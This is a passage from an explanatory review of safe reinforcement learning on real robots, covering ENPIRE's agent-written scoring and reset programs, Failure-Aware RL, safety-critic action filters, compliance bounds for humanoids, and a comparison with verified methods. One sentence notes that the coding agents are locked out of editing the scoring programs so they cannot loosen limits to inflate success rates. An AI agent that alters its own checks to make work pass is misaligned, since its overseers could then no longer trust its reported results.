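Xiao and colleagues automated more of the process. Each of their eight stations has two six-joint arms and a coding agent that writes the training software, runs experiments and revises its methods. Before the experiments begin, the agents write programs that define the robots' movement limits, score each attempt and reset the scene. People give feedback on these programs and record a few minutes of successful and failed attempts, which the agents use to tune the scoring program. The agents can't change the programs once the experiments start, so they can't loosen the limits to raise the success rate.

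If an arm leaves its permitted region or exceeds a movement limit, the attempt counts as a failure and the reset program takes over. To reset a graphics-card insertion task, for example, the program finds the card with cameras, uses the gripper's torque to check that its grip is firm, pulls the card out and plans a collision-free path to the starting position. Attempts can begin just before the difficult part of the task, which reduces free movement.

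The gripper has a force limit, so if a pin misses its hole, the attempt stalls without the robot pushing hard enough to damage the pin, the fixture or itself. Xiao and colleagues consider this essential because nobody stands by to intervene. The arm's other joints follow position commands without this force limit, so the movement limits are the main protection against an elbow hitting the table.

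The robots learned to insert pins into 4-millimetre holes, seat a graphics card and cut a zip tie. A single station needed more than an hour and a half to learn pin insertion and about five hours for the T-shaped block. Eight stations working together cut these times to about 40 minutes and two hours. For pin insertion, that is 5.3 station-hours, over three times the single station's 1.5. Each robot is idle for more of that time, but together they could still make more risky attempts.

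The reported success rate of 99% allows up to eight tries per task, so a success may include several failed contacts. If the tries were independent, a policy that succeeds on only 44% of them would reach 99%, though they are not independent because the robot can learn from a failed attempt. The failed contacts are acceptable if the gripper's force limit makes each one harmless. Xiao and colleagues say that the limit prevents damage, but they don't report how many parts broke or how often an arm hit something.

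### Predicting failures before they happen

In *Failure-Aware RL* (2026), Li, Lei and colleagues did count failures during real training. Their method adds two neural networks to the policy that learns the task. The first is a *world model*, which predicts how the robot and its surroundings will change and whether a failure will occur. At each step, it simulates the next H steps under the task policy and adds up the predicted risk:

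C = Σᵢ γⁱ·cᵢ, for i from 0 to H

where cᵢ is the predicted failure signal at step i and γ makes later failures count less. If C is above a threshold, the second network, a recovery policy, chooses the action. Both networks stay fixed while the robot learns, because there are too few real failures to retrain them reliably.

The world model can recognize failures only if its training data includes some. For each task, a person spent 30 to 60 minutes steering the robot by remote control to record successful attempts, recoveries and deliberate failures. A person can stage such failures slowly and with cheap objects, but some, such as a humanoid's fall, are hard to make harmless.

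A Franka arm then trained for 50 episodes on each of three tasks: pushing an object without hitting a wall, pushing one past a decorative flower that a person kept moving, and kicking a ball across uneven turf without letting it leave the field. Adding the two extra networks reduced failures by an average of 73.1% compared with the same learning algorithm alone, and also improved the robot's performance.

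About 27% of the failures remained. In the earlier example of an arm with six expected repairs at $20,000 each, the same reduction would leave 1.6 repairs and about $32,000 of damage. But most failures in these tasks would not damage a robot, since someone only has to fetch a ball that leaves the field. The figure for the real robot also counts steps spent in failure, so one long failure can add more to it than several short ones.

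The reduction was smaller in simulation, averaging 43.6% across four tasks. During a million steps of training, between 879 and 3,393 episodes per task still ended in failure, with the most in a task where the robot pushed a fragile object around a wall. Looking ahead with a world model worked better than an earlier method that estimates risk directly from the current state and action. The earlier method led to 92% more failures in the ball task.

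Li and colleagues prove that replacing risky actions can improve learning if the recovery policy usually succeeds, but they don't prove a limit on the number of failures. Their real system updated only about five times a second, so an arm moving at half a metre per second would travel about 10 centimetres between updates.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained a similar predictor, called a *safety critic*, for a simulated four-legged robot. The critic estimates whether the robot will stay upright for the next half second, and a filter corrects actions that would lower this estimate. Looking a full second ahead tended to work worse, because the longer prediction was harder to learn and made the filter too cautious.

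The filter is active during training, but the critic learns from the robot's own falls what leads to a fall. Ju and colleagues show that the trained robot copes better with pushes, faulty actions and uneven ground, but not that it could have learned on hardware without falling.

Their filter also makes smaller corrections when the networks in the critic disagree. If a correction has to raise the safety estimate by some amount, the filter multiplies the full correction by

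‖a‖² / ( ‖a‖² + σ²/λ )

where a is how strongly the action affects the estimate, σ is the disagreement and λ is a constant. When σ²/λ equals ‖a‖², the filter makes only half of the correction. This avoids large changes based on an unreliable prediction, and the critic compensates in part by giving more weight to its most pessimistic networks. But in an unfamiliar state, where methods based on error bars would forbid the action, this filter may let much of it through. In one version, the filter takes the direction of the correction from the simulator's equations, and Ju and colleagues warn that errors in those equations can make it push the action the wrong way.

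*SafeExplorer*, which reduces falls with a recovery policy, makes its limits explicit: it does not replace emergency stops, human supervision or formal validation.

### Softer contact

A robot can also reduce damage by yielding when it touches something, which engineers call *compliance*. The opposite is stiffness, measured as the force needed to push the robot a given distance out of position. If a robot's hand tries to reach a point 5 centimetres behind a wall's surface, it presses on the wall with about 50 newtons at a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, and about 20 newtons at 400 newtons per metre.

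In *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, He and Nakamura (2026) worked out how a learned policy affects stiffness. In many humanoids, the policy outputs a target position for each joint, and a simple controller pulls the joint toward it with stiffness K_p. If an outside force moves the joint, the policy also moves the target. The combined stiffness is

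K = K_p·(1 − αJ)

where J is how strongly the policy's output changes with the joint's position and α scales the output. With K_p = 100, α = 0.25 and J = 2, the target gives way with the joint and K falls to 50. With J = −2, the policy pushes back and K rises to 150. An ordinary Lipschitz bound limits the size of J in either direction, so making it very small only brings K close to K_p. He and Nakamura instead penalized stiffness above a chosen limit, which let them train joints softer than the controller alone.

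They trained policies in simulation and tested them on a physical G1. When a 2.5-kilogram weight on a rope jerked the robot's hand downward, the hand settled in 1.2 seconds, compared with 2.4 for an ordinary policy. When the robot stepped on soft pads, its body rocked about half as much.

In simulation, He and Nakamura set the hand's stiffness limit to 200 newtons per metre but measured about 400 under a steady load. They trained the policy with a penalty rather than a constraint it must satisfy, so a designer would have to measure the stiffness before relying on it.

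Compliance also does little to reduce the force at the first instant of an impact. The policy acts only 50 times a second, and a fast impact can be over before its next action. The peak force then depends mainly on the robot's speed, its moving mass and the hardness of the surfaces. A soft policy helps most after the first instant, when a stiff one would keep pushing. He and Nakamura's results make reduced damage plausible, but they measured how much the robot shook after disturbances, not contact forces or broken parts.

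### How these methods compare with verified ones

The table compares four of these methods with ATACOM, the verified method with the strongest evidence from learning on hardware.

| Method | What people must supply | Hardest tasks on hardware | Known remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CBF-RL* | Simulator, barrier functions | Humanoid avoiding obstacles and climbing stairs | 7.3% failures in simulated tests without the filter |
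| AutoSERL | One demonstration, two recovery points, a small workspace | Inserting plugs, hanging up objects, opening a drawer | No count of harmful contacts |
| *ENPIRE* | Feedback on the agents' programs, a few minutes of recorded successes and failures, force-limited gripper | Inserting a graphics card, cutting a zip tie | No count of harmful contacts |
| *Failure-Aware RL* | 30 to 60 minutes of demonstrations per task, including failures | Pushing past a moving obstacle, kicking a ball | 27% of the failures without the method |
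| ATACOM | Model of the arm, 21 constraints | Air hockey | Small violations, limited in size if the model's error is |

Methods without a proof also need prior knowledge, but it is easier to obtain. A technician can record a demonstration in a minute, while a bound on the error in a robot's dynamics model may take weeks of measurements and still be wrong. This is one reason these methods have spread to tasks for which nobody has written usable safety equations.

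They also suit tasks that require the robot to touch things, which a barrier on distance would prevent. AutoSERL and ENPIRE allow contact and limit its consequences.

A proof shows which assumptions an engineer has to check. If the brakes, sensors and model meet them, the guarantee holds even for policies the robot has not learned yet. A low failure rate from 50 episodes describes only the policies that ran in those episodes.

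Engineers can also combine the two approaches. ENPIRE resets an arm after it has crossed a limit, but a filter that accounts for braking distance could stop the arm before it gets there. For example, an arm that moves at half a metre per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared has to start braking 2.5 centimetres from the edge. The filter would need a model of the arm's braking but not of the pin, the hole or the contact between them, and the robot could still learn freely inside the workspace.
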